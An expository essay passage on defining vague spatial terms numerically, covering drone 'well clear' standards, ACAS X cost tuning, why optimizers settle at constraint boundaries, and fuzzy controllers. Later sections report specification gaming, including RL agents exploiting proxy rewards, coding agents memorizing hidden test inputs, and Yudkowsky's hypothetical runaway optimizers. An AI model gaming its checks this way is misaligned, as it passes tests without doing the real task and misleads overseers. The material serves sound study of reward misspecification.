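Aviation engineers had to choose a fixed minimum of this kind when unmanned aircraft began to share airspace with piloted ones. US flight rules require everyone operating an aircraft to watch for and avoid other aircraft, and a pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The rules do not define the phrase. Two aircraft 10 miles apart are well clear and two that pass 50 ft apart are not, but at half a mile pilots could be unsure even if they knew all the measurements. *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations* (Hardy, Jack and Hoffler) describes the standard as qualitative because it depends on the ability, judgement and preferences of the pilot in command. *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*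 (Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes, 2011) suggests that the rule-makers probably chose subjective wording on purpose.

An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to watch for other aircraft. It carries a "detect and avoid" system, which finds nearby aircraft with radar and other sensors, alerts a remote pilot and suggests a manoeuvre. The software needs a numerical definition of "well clear" to compute when to send an alert. Engineers also need one to test the software, because they simulate millions of encounters and count those in which the drone failed to stay well clear, which requires a yes or no for each encounter.

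A workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had already defined "well clear" in words, as being able to keep a safe distance from other aircraft so as not to set off a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Weibel and colleagues object that this distance would depend on which pilot or system was doing the avoiding, and could change with every new system. The definition also uses "safe distance", which is no easier to compute than "well clear".

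### What pilots took the phrase to mean

In *Well Clear*, Ott (2014) asked 34 licensed pilots to show where the well-clear boundary lies. Half were airline or commercial pilots, and half were general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small private aircraft. Each pilot watched a flat traffic display with their own aircraft at the centre while another aircraft approached on a collision course from one of eight directions. They had no window view and no control over the flight. Their only task in each of 64 trials was to click the mouse when they felt the other aircraft had crossed the boundary.

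On average, pilots clicked when the other aircraft was 35,701 ft away (almost 7 miles) if it came from straight ahead, but only 15,559 ft away if it came from directly behind. Because aircraft meeting head-on close the gap much faster, the longer distance left less time before a collision, 38 seconds compared with 149 seconds from behind. Ott concluded that pilots probably judge traffic ahead by time and traffic behind by distance.

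Responses varied widely around these averages. In one set of head-on trials, the mean was 36,121 ft and the standard deviation was 23,849 ft, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean ran from about 12,000 ft to 60,000 ft. General aviation pilots had larger boundaries than airline pilots in every direction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Ott estimated that a proper comparison would need about 240 pilots. The task also required a click in every trial, so it would have produced a boundary whether or not the pilots had one in mind.

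Flying faster moved the boundary outwards, and adding background traffic at altitudes where it posed no danger moved it slightly inwards. The effect of traffic only just reached significance, but it fits Costello and Kelleher's finding that two things seem less near each other when a third is present. When Ott asked whether the pilots were comfortable with "well clear" as it stood, 56% said yes and about a third said no, so most didn't seem to want a number.

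### The definition step by step

The drone's designers needed one all the same. RTCA, an organisation that writes technical standards for aviation, gave the work to its Special Committee 228, which published a standard in 2017. Trujillo, Jack and Tsakpinis, in *En Route Detect and Avoid Well Clear in Terminal Area Landing Pattern*, set out its definition for drones flying en route, away from airports. A drone loses well clear when all three of these conditions hold at the same moment:

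1. Modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds, or the horizontal range is at most 4,000 ft.
2. The projected horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 ft.
3. The vertical separation is at most 450 ft.

Plain tau is the range between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. For two aircraft on a collision course at constant speed, it is the time left before they meet. Engineers took it from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots of large airliners to climb or descend when a collision threatens.

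Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, explain why plain tau is not enough. Suppose a drone drifts towards another aircraft at 20 ft per second. With a threshold of 35 seconds, it would remain well clear until the two were 700 ft apart, and a sudden turn at that range would leave almost no time to react. Modified tau deals with slow approaches by adding a distance:

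modified tau = (DMOD² − r²) / (r × range rate)

Here r is the horizontal range and DMOD, short for "distance modification", is 4,000 ft. The range rate is the change in range per second, so it is negative when the aircraft are getting closer. Modified tau falls to zero as the range shrinks to 4,000 ft, however slow the approach. The drifting drone now loses well clear at about 4,365 ft instead of 700 ft.

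For a faster case, suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are on a collision course and closing at 300 ft per second. When they are 12,000 ft apart,

modified tau = (4,000² − 12,000²) / (12,000 × −300) = 35.6 seconds,

and the drone is well clear. One second later they are 11,700 ft apart, and

modified tau = (4,000² − 11,700²) / (11,700 × −300) = 34.4 seconds,

so it is not. A collision was 40 seconds away in the first case and is 39 seconds away in the second. This is one step of a sorites, and the standard simply puts the cut-off inside it.

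The projected miss distance is how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest if both kept their present course and speed. Without this condition, two aircraft converging quickly would violate the standard even if they were going to pass miles apart. Hardy and colleagues point out that a drone can therefore satisfy the standard by turning to a heading with a large enough projected miss, without first moving 4,000 ft to the side. Suppose it is flying straight at a hovering helicopter 8,000 ft away. If it turns 31 degrees, and we ignore the time the turn takes, the projected miss distance rises from zero to about 4,120 ft and the drone is immediately well clear again, though no farther from the helicopter.

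The vertical condition uses only the current height difference, so an aircraft 460 ft above the drone and descending towards it is still well clear for the moment. The definition combines this condition with a straight-line forecast of horizontal motion, so the result can change whenever either aircraft turns. The vase test, by contrast, used clearance over the whole path.

For traffic ahead, the result is close to what Ott's pilots wanted. Their average distance and time imply a closing speed of about 940 ft per second, and at that speed modified tau reaches 35 seconds at about 33,300 ft, compared with the pilots' 35,701 ft. For traffic behind, the implied closing speed is about 104 ft per second, which puts the boundary at about 6,200 ft, less than half of the pilots' 15,559 ft. The pilots' answers varied so widely that the match ahead could easily be a coincidence, and the committee based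 its numbers mainly on other considerations.

### How the engineers chose the numbers

One consideration was the risk of a near mid-air collision. That phrase is also spatially vague, and the industry defines it as two aircraft passing within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Weibel and colleagues proposed that "well clear" should end where this risk first becomes unacceptable. They simulated ten million pairs of flight paths, based on a year of US radar data, and recorded how often an aircraft in a given position went on to a near mid-air collision if nobody took avoiding action. The probability was 10% for an aircraft at the same altitude and 4,000 ft directly ahead. It fell to 5% at about 8,000 ft ahead but at a much shorter distance behind, partly because few aircraft overtake each other.

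The simulation gives a probability for each position, but someone still has to decide which probability is acceptable. *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019) reports that the government research panel behind the 2015 definition required a probability below 5% once a drone had lost well clear. The definition achieved 2.2%.

Several definitions can meet the same target. Johnson and colleagues compared three candidates, two of which the panel had tuned to an equal collision risk of 1.5%. One had a horizontal distance of 6,000 ft, a modified tau of 30 seconds and a height of 475 ft, plus a second time limit for aircraft approaching each other's altitude. The other had 4,000 ft, 35 seconds and 700 ft, without the second time limit. Many encounters would count as well clear under one and not under the other. Both are sharpenings of "well clear", as the last section used the term, and because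 their collision risk is equal, it is no reason to prefer either.

The third candidate kept the 4,000 ft and 35 seconds but lowered the height to 450 ft, and this became the standard. By convention, US controllers accept 500 ft of vertical separation between an aircraft flying by sight and one flying by instruments, so a threshold of 700 ft would count many pairs as violations even though everyone involved considered them properly separated. Cone, Wu and Lee, in *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft*, add that even 500 ft would risk setting off alerts for such traffic.

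The horizontal size came largely from TCAS. If a drone came close enough to trigger TCAS, its remote pilot might get an instruction to climb from one system and then to descend from the other. The committee therefore made the well-clear region big enough to cover most of the area where TCAS gives instructions. According to Hardy and colleagues, the region also must not be so big that it interferes with air traffic control.

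Only the collision risk is obviously part of what a pilot means by "well clear". The height depends on a convention for separating aircraft, and the horizontal size depends on the design of another machine, so both could change without changing what the phrase means. The numbers can still be reasonable, because a standard has to work with the systems already in use and the ordinary meaning of the phrase is compatible with many different numbers.

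Like "near", "well clear" also covers different distances in different settings. Trujillo and colleagues simulated a drone on its final approach to a runway while another aircraft flew the usual circuit for landing by sight. One leg of this circuit runs parallel to the runway, often within 4,000 ft of its centreline, so an aircraft flying it correctly could put the drone in violation of well clear. This could happen more than 4 nautical miles from the runway, and in some cases when the other aircraft was 2 nautical miles away and no threat. The resulting alerts might make the remote pilot abandon a good landing. Trujillo and colleagues suggest a tighter definition near airports.

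### Rival definitions for other aircraft

The committee later adopted a smaller region for "non-cooperative" aircraft, which carry no transponder, the device that answers radio signals from other aircraft and from the ground. TCAS can't detect these aircraft, so the main reason for the large region does not apply. The large region also required a radar that could detect a sizeable aircraft 6.7 nautical miles away. Serres puts the weight of such a radar at more than 50 lb, too heavy for many medium-sized drones.

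Chen, Gill and colleagues, in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, compared four smaller candidates with the original. Their horizontal distances ranged from 1,500 to 2,500 ft and their modified tau thresholds from 0 to 25 seconds, all with the same 450 ft of height. They simulated a million encounters each for medium-sized and large drones, using a model of how a remote pilot responds to alerts. For the medium-sized drones, every definition prevented more than 97% of near mid-air collisions, and the differences between definitions were not statistically significant. They preferred the candidate with no time condition because the alerts worked best with it. The committee also chose that candidate, a cylinder extending 2,200 ft horizontally and 450 ft above and below the drone.

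These simulations mostly assumed perfect sensors. When the researchers limited the radar range to 2 nautical miles, the original definition did much worse. A drone can't keep an aircraft out of a region that extends beyond its radar range, so a larger threshold isn't always safer.

Small drones, which weigh 55 lb or less, have a third definition. According to AOPA's *Safe separation defined*, an article from an association of US pilots and aircraft owners, the government panel arrived at 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically between a small drone and a manned aircraft. This was a working definition that still needed validation. The three versions are as follows:

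| Encounter | Horizontal distance | Modified tau | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger drone and aircraft with a transponder | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 450 ft |
| Larger drone and aircraft without one | 2,200 ft | none | 450 ft |
| Small drone and manned aircraft | 2,000 ft | none | 250 ft |

In the earlier example of two aircraft closing at 300 ft per second, the drone loses well clear at about 11,850 ft if the other aircraft has a transponder. If it has none, the drone remains well clear for another 32 seconds, until the aircraft are 2,200 ft apart and about 7 seconds from colliding. A person in the other aircraft might not see why a transponder should matter so much to whether the drone is well clear. In practice the drone's pilot should get an alert much sooner, because the software multiplies the horizontal distance by about 1.52 and first calls for a manoeuvre when it predicts that the other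 aircraft will enter this larger region within 60 seconds.

US rules for drones flying beyond their operators' sight are still changing. In January 2026, the FAA asked for further comments on right-of-way and detect-and-avoid provisions (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). It sent its final rule for government review on 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the text was not yet public.

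### ACAS X and a missing cost

A definition of "well clear" can serve as a pass-or-fail test without anyone optimizing it. In ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, a computer works out the system's behaviour by minimizing a written cost function. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of work on this function. TCAS runs on a large collection of hand-written rules, and even a small set of changes to them took nearly six years to develop and validate. The ACAS X engineers instead assign a cost to each unwanted event, such as a near mid-air collision, an alert, or an order that reverses an earlier one. The computer then finds the action with the lowest expected total cost for each situation and stores it in a table, which the aircraft consults once a second.

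The cost function is the objective, and the computation that fills the table is the optimizer. The collision cost applies only if the aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. If the aircraft's paths were known exactly, a pass at 501 ft would avoid this cost, much as a path 50 cm from the vase satisfies the robot's test. But the computation allows for uncertainty about how the aircraft will move and how the pilot will respond, so a predicted pass at 501 ft still has a considerable expected cost.

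The engineers' nine versions all led to substantially fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. The first three also issued fewer alerts, but they ordered more climbs and descents, which are the most disruptive alerts because the pilot has to change altitude. An order to level off is usually milder because the pilot often intends to level off anyway. The early cost function evidently penalized climbs and descents too little relative to level-off orders.

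The first version also reversed its orders to pilots nearly five times as often as TCAS did. In one simulated encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

The objective was incomplete and engineers later corrected it. Nothing suggests deliberate gaming, since the optimizer had no aim of its own. It found a way to avoid collisions that incurred few penalties, but the penalties did not yet reflect everything the engineers wanted. The outcome resembles specification gaming in one respect, since the system did well on what the objective measured and badly on something else the engineers cared about. But the engineers were still developing the objective and looking for exactly this kind of fault.

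The engineers ran ACAS X and TCAS through the same encounters, including more than 100,000 that US monitoring stations had recorded in normal operations. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, so they didn't need an absolute threshold for how much disruption pilots would accept. They also examined hundreds of encounters one by one. When they found behaviour that pilots would dislike, they described it in general terms, measured how often it occurred, and changed the costs.

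To reduce the disruptive orders, they raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew the more an order differed from the aircraft's current rate of climb or descent. They also raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. In one example, a descending aircraft met another that climbed and then levelled off. TCAS told the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, then to level off. The tuned ACAS X waited a little longer and gave a single order to level off, which the pilot already intended to do.

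The final version of ACAS X had 59% less collision risk than TCAS and 28% fewer disruptive alerts. It also issued 59% fewer alerts overall, according to the paper's abstract and summary of results, although one passage gives 50%. But it strengthened an order after giving it, for example by telling a pilot to climb faster, 6% more often than TCAS did. Holland and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ACAS X now tends to start with the mildest safe order, which it sometimes has to strengthen if the aircraft continue to converge.

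## Why an optimizer settles at the boundary

The computation behind ACAS X covers too many uncertain situations to check by hand. The example of the robot and the vase is a much smaller problem that can be solved exactly with school mathematics. The solution shows why the distance the robot keeps from the vase tends to equal the threshold.

### The shortest path past the vase

On a map marked in metres, the vase is at (0, 0), the robot is at (−5, 0) and the door is at (5, 0), all treated as points. The planner must find the shortest path from the robot to the door with a clearance of at least d, so the path may touch the circle of radius d around the vase but not enter it.

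Imagine a string that runs from the robot to the door past one side of a solid disc of radius d. When someone pulls it tight, the string goes straight until it touches the disc, follows the edge for a while, and then goes straight to the door. Each straight piece is a tangent, so it meets the disc's radius at a right angle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives its length as √(25 − d²). The arc between the tangents covers an angle of 2 arcsin(d/5) radians, and multiplying this by the radius gives the arc's length. The whole path measures

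L(d) = 2√(25 − d²) + 2d arcsin(d/5).

For a threshold of 0.5 m, each tangent is 4.975 m long and the arc is 0.1 m long. The route around the other side of the vase is the same length, so the planner can take either.

In *Planning Near-Optimal Corridors amidst Obstacles*, Wein, van den Berg and Halperin find the same path shape for a single point obstacle. The path can enter the circle, but every metre inside it counts as longer, and the best path still runs along the edge.

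| Threshold d | Shortest path L(d) | Extra length per extra metre of clearance, at d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10.05 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 m | 10.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 2 m | 10.81 m | 0.82 m |

The shortest path allowed has a clearance of exactly d. If the threshold is 0.5 m, for example, a path with a clearance of 0.6 m must be at least L(0.6) = 10.07 m long, which is longer than L(0.5). Any other path with a clearance above the threshold is also longer than necessary, because L(d) increases with d.

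If the programmer writes "more than 0.5 m" instead of "at least 0.5 m", there is no shortest path. A path at 0.51 m is longer than one at 0.501 m, which is longer than one at 0.5001 m, and so on. LaValle makes this point in *Shortest-Path Roadmaps* about robots that must not touch an obstacle. He lets the path touch the obstacle during the calculation, then moves it out very slightly, which adds almost nothing to its length.

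### What extra clearance costs

The last column of the table comes from differentiating L(d). The derivative has three terms, two of which are 2d/√(25 − d²) with opposite signs. They cancel, leaving

L′(d) = 2 arcsin(d/5).

The figures for the slowly drifting robot came from this formula.

A constraint is active when the best solution lies exactly on its limit, as the robot's path does. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel give each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how fast the best achievable result gets worse as the constraint tightens. Here it is 2 arcsin(d/5). Under a rule called complementary slackness, only an active constraint can have a positive multiplier. Boyd and colleagues prove this under a condition that usually holds for convex problems. The robot's problem is not convex, because averaging a path to the left of the vase with one to the right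 gives a path straight through it, but the direct calculation gives the same pattern.

"Slackness" here means clearance above the threshold. The shortest path has none, because it departs from what the owner meant as far as the test allows.

Extra clearance always lengthens the path, and the objective doesn't reward it, so the best path has only as much clearance as the threshold requires. Increasing the clearance from 50 cm to 2 m would turn a borderline case into a clear one and add 76 cm to the path, or about a second and a half at half a metre per second. The owner would surely accept that, but a planner that minimizes length would reject the change even if it added only a millimetre.

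The programmer's arbitrary choice therefore affects every trip. If ordinary usage lets "near" end anywhere from 30 to 120 cm, any threshold in that range produces a robot that always passes at a borderline distance. *The Visibility-Voronoi Complex*, by Wein, van den Berg and Halperin, describes a diagram of possible routes with an adjustable clearance, c. When c is zero, the routes graze the obstacles. As c grows without limit, they become the routes that stay as far from the obstacles as possible. The designer chooses c, and the shortest-path search can't evaluate that choice.

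### Getting close to something

An optimizer also stops at the boundary when it is told to get close to something. Suppose the owner says "go close to the door", and the programmer asks for the shortest path that ends within 1 m of it. The robot drives 9 m and stops 1 m from the door, at the edge of the permitted region. If the owner wanted the robot to open the door, it can't, because its 48 cm arm doesn't reach the handle from there. A limit of 40 cm would have worked, but the programmer would have had to know that the robot needed to reach the handle.

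"Close to" often also implies staying for a while. If the robot has another job across the room and the test only requires it to arrive, the quickest plan is to reach the rim and leave at once. Rewarding each arrival creates a worse problem, because driving back and forth across the rim earns more reward than waiting by the door.

A program that checks the robot's position only at intervals leaves another gap. Suppose the robot must stay 50 cm from the vase, moves at 0.8 m per second, and reports its position once a second. It can report from one point on the edge of the forbidden circle, drive straight across for 80 cm, and report again from another point on the edge. Both reports pass, although halfway between them the robot was 30 cm from the vase:

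√(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3.

This route is about 3 cm shorter than the best route that stays outside the circle, so a planner that minimizes length and has the report schedule will choose it. At 1 m per second, the robot could cross the whole circle between reports and hit the vase.

### Edge instantiation

A path 50 cm from a vase is at the edge of what the test allows, but it is not bizarre. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a powerful optimizer will often produce bizarre results. He uses the term "edge instantiation" to mean that the option that scores highest on a written goal tends to be an extreme case that the goal's author would not recognise as what they asked for.

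One of his examples is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring result would be a vast number of molecule-sized smiley faces. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the optimizer would shrink them even though nobody had asked for small ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the general pattern, in which an optimizer that maximizes some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extremes.

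This can also happen to the robot. If the owner asks for the fastest crossing, the planner sets the speed to the motor's limit and still passes the vase at 50 cm. If the programmer instead maximizes clearance from the vase, the robot scrapes along the side wall, 2.5 m away, because the room allows no more distance.

Yudkowsky also argues that simple repairs often replace one problem with another. Suppose an agent filling a cauldron scores higher for more water, so it floods the building. Its designer forbids it to move more than 50 kg of material. The agent then uses its 50 kg to build other agents, which flood the building. Changing the goal to a pass-or-fail test of four buckets may not help either. If filling the cauldron once gives a 99.9% chance that it is full, and building more agents to refill it raises this to 99.99%, an agent that maximizes the chance of passing will build them.

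These cases are hypothetical, and Yudkowsky's claim about most written goals is a conjecture. It assumes that the optimizer can find and carry out such plans, and that what people want is too complicated to write down in full. If people could write it down in full, the highest-scoring option would be the best one. Vagueness plays little part in the cauldron example, because a cauldron in a flooded building is full by anyone's standard, and the problem is that the instruction left out the rest of the building.

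### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, from 2007, involves a spatial phrase. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

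The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user can't enter "get my mother out of the building". Instead, the user identifies her by pointing the pump's scanner at a photograph, then makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

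"Out of the building" is much less vague than "near the vase". People might disagree about somebody standing in the doorway, but rarely about anyone else. The user replaced this condition with a distance, which has no natural stopping point. A pass-or-fail test for being outside would have removed the reward for going farther, but a body on the pavement would have passed it too.

Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the user would consider when judging the result. In a note added in 2024, he said the story is about how complicated human values are. He did not mean it to predict that a highly intelligent AI would be unable to understand them.

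Some readers think the pump would be safer than the story suggests. It only selects among events that could have happened anyway, and firefighters rescue people far more often than explosions throw them clear. The chance that the pump ends on a particular outcome is proportional to

ordinary probability of the outcome × (1 − its reset probability).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescue ordinarily has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and the explosion has a 1 in a million chance. If neither causes a reset, the rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if the function rewards distance so steeply that the pump always keeps the explosion and keeps the rescue only once in a million times, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue.

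The result also depends on how improbable the demand is. If the user insists that the mother be more than 100 m away within five seconds, no firefighter can move her that far in time, so only strange outcomes can meet the demand. If the limit is twenty minutes, an ordinary rescue will probably meet it. On this view, many wishes are fairly safe, and the dangerous ones combine a demanding goal with strong selection.

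Others answer that the relevant probabilities are physical ones, which may look nothing like a person's expectations. A fire may develop almost deterministically over a few minutes, and the pump could then save the mother only through an extremely unlikely coincidence among particles. Nobody knows which coincidence would be the least improbable. But as one reader pointed out, if this is why the pump produces strange results, the fault lies at least partly with the machine, and we can learn less about wishes from the story.

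The dispute matters for the robot because a route planner takes the shortest path allowed instead of sampling from ordinary behaviour. If people crossing the room pass the vase at distances spread evenly from zero to 2.5 m, a robot that picked their paths at random until one passed the 50 cm test would come within a centimetre of the threshold on about one trip in 200. The planner would do so on every trip. Quantilizers, a proposed kind of weaker optimizer, are meant to behave more like the random picker.

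### When the best path keeps its distance

The calculation assumes that extra clearance makes the path longer. If the vase stands 1 m to one side of the straight line, that line is still the shortest path, and the robot passes at twice the required distance without travelling farther. The threshold is then inactive, and its multiplier is zero.

If the objective leaves out path length, it also doesn't favor passing at 50 cm. Every path that passes the test scores equally well, and the robot takes whichever one its search finds first. Wein and colleagues note that if the designer cares only about clearance from obstacles, high-clearance paths are easy to find with a standard construction called the Voronoi diagram, which marks the points equally far from two or more obstacles. With the side walls counted as obstacles, the robot would pass midway between the vase and a wall, 1.25 m from each.

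An objective can favour more clearance even when it makes the path longer. Suppose the designer adds a danger penalty of 0.4 divided by the clearance in metres. The total of path length and penalty is 10.85 at 50 cm, 10.60 at 1 m and 11.01 at 2 m, and the minimum is at almost exactly 1 m. Moving the 50 cm threshold to 40 or 60 cm would no longer change the path. Uncertainty about the other aircraft has a similar effect in ACAS X. The danger penalty is a simple case of graded scoring, and the designer has to justify the 0.4.

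*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) found that a pass-or-fail test is usually not harmless, even if it ignores only small differences. The paper calls a written reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If an agent may choose its behaviour with any probabilities, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a goal.

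An invented example with three paths shows why probabilities matter:

| Path | Test result | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m from the vase | 1 | 10 |
| 50 cm from the vase | 1 | 6 |
| 10 cm from the vase | 0 | 0 |

If the robot must pick one path for every trip, a higher test score always means a better outcome for the owner. This no longer holds if it can mix paths. A robot that takes the 2 m path on 90% of trips and the 10 cm path on the rest scores 0.9 on the test and is worth 9 to the owner. If it switches to the 50 cm path on every trip, its test score rises to 1 but its value to her falls to 6. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable rewards always exist when the set of behaviours is finite, as in the first case. For mixed behaviour, they prove that some change raises the test score while making the owner worse off, but not that a given optimizer will find it.

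### Finer control and stronger search

A crude search can keep the robot away from the threshold by accident. Suppose the planner can use only lanes that run parallel to the straight line, 40 cm apart. One lane runs through the vase and the next passes at 40 cm, which is too close, so the robot takes the lane at 80 cm. With lanes 10 cm apart, it would take the one at exactly 50 cm. The finer planner does better on the written objective but passes closer to the vase.

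Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed objectives more. They trained agents in four simulated environments using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The agents were trained on a flawed reward, or proxy, and the researchers measured the true reward separately. In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged, but those with larger ones stopped before joining, which kept the more numerous motorway cars moving fast and left the agent's own car stuck.

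The researchers varied the size of the network, the length of training, the noise in what the agent observed, and how finely it could control its actions. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. This result is the closest parallel to the narrower lanes. Only five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and in four of those the fall came abruptly at some level of capability.

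Those agents were small and specialised, and results for language models since then have been mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models in one coding environment exploited a flawed checker only above a certain size, at which they could also work out, when asked directly, how it judged their answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. The models gamed their objectives without any training on the tasks, and models as large as 14 billion parameters still did so.

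The kind of training may matter as much as size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models on tasks that use software tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the evaluation 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites these figures, calls them suggestive evidence about one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

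*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the features in ways the written specification already required. All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones differed widely. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, though never zero.

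Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it was deliberate exploitation, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But a weak model that tries honestly to build a database and fails also produces a gap, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect better programming. The gap among the worst tenth of runs also widened with task size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

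The typical gap never disappeared as the agents kept revising their programs, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Keeping the version with the best visible score sometimes preserved a real improvement. But with one agent, it produced the largest gap of the three search methods, because the version that did best on the visible tests was often a poor program.

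## Fuzzy controllers, and what changes when a degree of truth is maximized

An obvious way to stop the robot from settling at exactly 50 cm is to replace its test with a curve that changes gradually with distance. Engineers have controlled machines with such curves since the 1970s, often with good results. Those machines used the curves to choose an action in their current situation, whereas an optimizer uses them to choose which situation to bring about, and it can choose one that the curves' designers never considered.

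### Degrees for ordinary words

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced membership functions, curves that assign degrees from 0 to 1, to describe classes that things can belong to partially. Zadeh's example is the class of numbers much greater than 1, in which 5 has a degree of 0.01, 10 has 0.2, 100 has 0.95 and 500 has 1. He calls such a curve "precise, albeit subjective".

Suppose the designer decides that everything up to 0.5 m from the vase is near it to degree 1 and everything beyond 2 m to degree 0, with a straight line in between:

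near(d) = (2 − d) / 1.5, for d from 0.5 to 2 m.

At 1.1 m, "near" has degree 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. Zadeh's rule for "not" subtracts the degree from 1, so if "far" means "not near", 1.1 m is far to degree 0.4. His rule for "and" takes the lower of two degrees, and his rule for "or" takes the higher.

Zadeh also shows how to convert degrees back into categories. The designer picks two levels, say 0.8 and 0.2, and counts a distance as near if its degree is at least 0.8, not near if it is at most 0.2, and undecided otherwise. On this curve, those levels correspond to 0.8 m and 1.7 m, a pair of thresholds like those in Minock and Mollevik's restaurant database.

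### How a fuzzy controller works

A controller is a program that repeatedly measures a machine's state and adjusts its settings. A fuzzy controller does this with rules written in ordinary words. Suppose the robot has two rules: if the vase is near, drive at 0.1 m/s, and if the vase is far, drive at 1.0 m/s. The controller then goes through these steps several times a second:

1. It measures the distance to the vase, say 1.1 m.
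2. It looks up the degrees on the curve, 0.6 for "near" and 0.4 for "far".
3. It applies each rule to the degree that the rule's condition holds.
4. It averages the two speeds, weighted by those degrees, and sends the result to the motors: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.46 m/s.

At 1.2 m from the vase the result is 0.52 m/s, so the robot speeds up gradually as it moves away. With a threshold at 1.1 m, it would jump from one speed to the other.

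Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, generalized this kind of rule. The "if" part uses fuzzy words, and the "then" part is a linear formula. The robot's rule for "near" could set the speed to 0.2 times the distance instead of a constant 0.1 m/s. Takagi and Sugeno also showed how to fit such rules to measurements of a process, and applied the method to water cleaning and steel-making. According to the textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems*, these rules make it possible to prove some control systems stable, but are less intuitive than rules with words on both sides.

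### The steam engine

The first fuzzy controller for a real machine used rules that stated both conditions and actions in words. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper, Mamdani and Assilian (1999) describe turning a human operator's rules of thumb into automatic control of a model steam engine. They set out to study how people might instruct a learning controller, but the rules alone turned out "far better than expected".

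*Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian's doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the details. Every ten seconds, the computer measured how far the boiler pressure and the engine speed were from their targets and how fast each was changing. It could then adjust the heat by up to seven steps in either direction and the throttle by up to two. The first version had eleven rules each for the heater and the throttle, using words such as "positive big" and "negative small".

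Suppose the pressure is four steps above its target and moving slowly back towards it. One rule prescribes a medium cut in heat when the pressure is well above target but slowly returning, and its condition holds to degree 0.9. Another prescribes a big cut when the pressure is far above target and not returning quickly, and its condition holds to degree 0.4. The controller caps the curve for "medium cut" at 0.9 and the curve for "big cut" at 0.4, then takes the higher of the two values for each possible change in heat. The result is highest at a cut of four steps, so the controller turns the heat down four steps.

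If several changes tied for the highest value, the controller took the middle one. Choosing the output with the highest degree can bring a threshold back. A robot that chose its speed this way, instead of averaging, would drive at 0.1 m/s anywhere within 1.25 m of the vase and at 1.0 m/s anywhere farther away. The steam engine's controller had many possible outputs and overlapping rules, which made large jumps less likely.

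In the first trials, the pressure rose well but wavered around its target. Assilian used a printout of the rules behind each action to find three weak ones, one of which did nothing when the pressure was slightly off target and drifting slowly away. He changed those three, added four more, and deleted two throttle rules. The second version held the pressure about as well as a conventional controller he had designed from a mathematical model of the engine, and better than the controllers he had tried to train by example.

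He also wrote rules that kept the throttle back until the boiler had built up pressure, as the driver of a steam train might. The engine stayed slow at first, but the pressure rose no faster, because the heater was already at full power. The controller had followed the rules correctly, but they hadn't achieved their purpose. He could see this happen and work out the reason from the printout.

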